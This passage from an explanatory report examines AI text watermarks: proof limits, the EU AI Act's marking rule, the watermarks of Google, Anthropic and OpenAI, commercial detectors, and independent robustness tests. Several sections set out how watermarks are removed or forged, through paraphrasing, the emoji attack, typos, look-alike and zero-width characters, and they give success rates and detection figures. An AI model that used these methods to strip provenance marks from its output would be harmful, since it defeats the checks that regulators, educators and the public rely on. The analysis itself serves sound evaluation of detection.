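The constants in the proof make the guarantee too weak to be practical. If the text has at least 6α of the maximum entropy, where α is now a parameter of the theorem, the watermark survives edits to fewer than α²/24 of the tokens. Since 6α cannot exceed 1, this is less than one edit per 864 tokens even for completely random text. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and text that averages 3 nats of entropy per token, the limit is about one edit per 12,700 tokens.

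The vocabulary requirement is even harder to meet. In the most favorable case, with a code of length 1,000, the proof needs more than 10^56 different tokens. The vocabularies in Wang and Li's survey have between 32,000 and 256,000. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating groups of consecutive tokens as single large tokens, and groups of 12 would be enough in this case. But if the program forms the groups by counting, one inserted token moves the boundary of every later group, which brings back the shifting problem that the code was meant to solve. Golowich and Moitra leave finding a version with a smaller vocabulary to future work.

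## What is known about deployed watermarks and detectors

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark text by influencing which tokens a model chooses. Their publications on editing mostly cover changes to words rather than characters.

### The EU requirement

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced text watermarks in 2026 to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. As the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains, Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

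Article 50(2) does not list the edits that a mark must survive or set a minimum detection rate. A provider whose watermark fails after a few typos can argue that nobody knows how to do much better. That argument is weaker if the watermark fails because of inserted zero-width characters, since a detector can easily delete them.

The law also leaves the choice of method open, so there is "no single EU watermark", as Silicon Canals puts it. Wang and Li point out that even a shared method would not make the marks compatible, because each provider applies it through its own tokenizer. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote a text would have to try each provider's detector.

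The obligation took effect on 2 August 2026. A timeline by Switas gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market. According to Information Age, the rules exempt "very short text", which carries too little signal for a watermark. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft are among the about 190 signatories of the accompanying code of practice.

### Google

Google has watermarked text in the Gemini app and website since May 2024. According to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), SynthID-Text performs well when someone crops a text, changes a few words or paraphrases it mildly. Thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence, and the watermark is weaker on factual answers. Google DeepMind also says the method isn't built to stop motivated adversaries directly.

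The announcement gives no figures for any of these edits and does not mention look-alike or invisible characters. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* describes a live experiment that Google ran on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. The experiment measured whether the watermark made answers worse, not whether it survived editing.

Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) describes the public version of SynthID-Text, in which developers set the length of the token sequence that determines each score. A longer sequence makes the watermark easier to detect but less robust to edits. The suggested value is five, so each score depends on a token and the four before it. By the survival formula used earlier, replacing 10% of the tokens at random would leave 59% of the scores intact, and replacing 25% would leave 24%.

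A SynthID Text detector needs the right tokenizer. Hugging Face tells developers that models can share a detector if they use the same tokenizer, and the example code in Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* computes scores directly from token IDs. Neither source describes deleting invisible characters or converting look-alike characters, though Google's own detector may clean submitted text before tokenizing it.

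Outsiders can't easily check whether a text carries Google's SynthID watermark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public checking portal that accepts images, video and audio, but not text. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a game developer asked whether text from Gemini's programming interface (API) was watermarked. The first person to reply said that it was not and that Google had no plans to add a watermark, but later corrected this and said that the text was watermarked. A further reply confirmed that there was no public tool for checking text from Google's hosted models. The open-source detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys.

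### Anthropic

Wang and Li list Claude and Gemini as models with deployed token-level watermarks, and Anthropic confirms this for Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, in which a key and "a few words that come before" determine each word choice. The watermark adds no hidden characters, so deleting such characters from a text can't remove it.

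Anthropic says that light edits probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that a rewrite that replaces every word will. If Claude uses a four-token context, as Google's public version does by default, replacing half of the tokens at random would leave only about 3% of the scores intact, so detection would fail long before every word had changed.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives a longer list of cases in which the detector may find nothing, including very short passages and text that has been heavily edited, paraphrased, translated or mixed with other writing. For six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may also be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. The cause is probably a technical one specific to those models, since Anthropic's warning doesn't apply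 to the newer ones. Less random sampling leaves fewer word choices for the watermark to use, but this would affect every model.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide. Its detector is in private preview for some business customers and for organizations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, universities and independent researchers. In its two explanations, Anthropic does not give a detection rate or a false-positive rate, or say whether the detector normalizes text.

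### OpenAI

OpenAI had a working text watermark two years before it released one. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company called its method highly accurate and effective even against localized tampering such as paraphrasing, but less robust when someone translated the text or had another model reword it.

OpenAI also said that a user could evade the watermark by asking the model to put a special character between all the words and then deleting that character. This is the emoji attack that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, and normalization cannot counter it. OpenAI concluded that these methods made the watermark trivial for bad actors to circumvent. It also worried that the watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

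OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). On 5 October it announced a text watermark for the EU in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

OpenAI's textGrain watermark slightly changes how the model randomly chooses between possible words or word pieces. OpenAI says that it adds no hidden characters or unusual punctuation and that a detector can find the pattern even after some edits. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that it covers eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that API customers anywhere can opt in. Researchers get access to the detector first.

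OpenAI has published detection rates, which Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but 17% after a quarter of the words change. These figures are much more modest than the 2024 description, though textGrain may be a different method.

By a rough calculation, changing 25% of the words removed about 57% of the watermark signal. This assumes that the 80% and 17% detection rates are both for 200-token passages and that the scores of ordinary and watermarked text follow bell curves of equal width. An 80% detection rate then means that the average watermarked passage scores 3.2 standard deviations above the average ordinary one, and a 17% rate means a difference of only 1.4. If each change had destroyed only the signal in its own word, 75% of the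 signal would have remained and the detector would still have caught about 52% of the passages. The larger loss is consistent with each change also disturbing the scores of the tokens after it.

Putting a typo or look-alike character in a quarter of the words should do at least as much damage as replacing those words, unless the detector first corrects the spelling or restores the original characters.

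In 2024, OpenAI warned that even a low false-positive rate would produce many false alarms across large volumes of text. If a university checked 10,000 passages written without ChatGPT, a 1% rate would mean about 100 false alarms.

### Companies that sell AI-text detectors

Companies such as GPTZero and Pangram don't have the watermark keys. Anthropic explains that these companies' software checks features of the writing instead, such as phrases that AI models overuse. Replacing letters with look-alike characters doesn't change the phrasing, so a detector that first restores the original letters can still recognize the style.

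GPTZero says it cleans incoming text, and Pangram reportedly does too. In the RAID competition, however, Pangram still missed more texts with look-alike characters than unaltered texts. A vendor's statement that it cleans text is therefore not enough to predict how its detector will handle a particular character.

### Independent tests

*Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) is the most detailed outside study of SynthID-Text's security. The researchers first queried the Gemini 1.5 API and looked for the statistical traces that a watermark leaves, but found no reliable evidence of one. This agreed with Google's statements at the time, which mentioned watermarking only in the Gemini app and website. The app and website were unsuitable for thousands of similar queries, so the researchers ran all their other tests on a local copy of SynthID-Text,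 with Llama-2-7B as the watermarked model.

On this copy, Jovanović and colleagues used a paraphrasing model to rewrite texts of about 1,000 tokens. They counted an attack as successful only if the paraphrase was good and escaped a detector set to flag one ordinary text in 1,000. More than 90% of the attempts against SynthID-Text succeeded, compared with 2% and 26% for two green-list watermarks. They attribute most of the difference to SynthID-Text's four-token context. Google claims robustness only to mild paraphrasing, so the result doesn't contradict its claim, but it suggests that the claim may cover little rewriting.

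The wide context makes it harder to forge the watermark, which means imitating it so that other text looks like the provider's. After collecting 30,000 watermarked responses, the researchers could forge the green-list watermarks in more than 80% of attempts but SynthID-Text in only 4%. With 90,000 responses, the SynthID-Text rate rose to 15%. Google's default settings therefore protect better against forgery than against removal, which may suit a company that doesn't want others to attribute harmful text to its model.

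None of these experiments used look-alike or invisible characters, and none used Google's own text detector. The public has no access to that detector, so outsiders can't repeat Zhang and colleagues' character-edit experiments on it. Researchers whom Anthropic or OpenAI approves are better able to run such experiments.

### Why live detectors may behave differently

Researchers who test a local copy have to choose their own keys and settings. Different random keys should give similar results on average, but the context width strongly affects them. If Google or Anthropic uses a shorter context than the public default, each edit damages the watermark less than the laboratory results suggest.

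The detector may differ too. SynthID-Text's public code includes a simple detector that averages the scores and a stronger one that developers train on examples. Jovanović and colleagues note that the trained detector learns to tell a particular model's watermarked text from human writing, so it also learns to recognize the model's style. Some traces of that style could survive edits that destroy the watermark.

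The threshold and the length of the text can affect detection as much as the edits do. The next table extends the textGrain calculation to a stricter threshold and to longer passages, assuming that the signal grows with the square root of length. Only the first row contains OpenAI's figures.

| Passage length | False-positive rate | Caught without edits | Caught after changes to 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
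| 200 tokens | 1% | 80% | 17% |
| 200 tokens | 0.1% | 53% | 4% |
| 800 tokens | 1% | over 99% | 66% |
| 800 tokens | 0.1% | over 99% | 36% |

Detection rates can range from 4% to 66% for the same watermark and the same rate of editing. A removal rate measured on 100-token texts is a poor guide to the result for a three-page essay, or for a provider that accepts very few false alarms.

Preprocessing could make the largest difference for character edits. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, normalizing the text at detection undid almost all the damage from look-alike characters. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI normalize text similarly, many of the laboratory attacks with look-alikes and zero-width characters would fail against their detectors, but typos would still work. A researcher with access to one of these detectors could check this by submitting the same watermarked passage with and without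 zero-width spaces.
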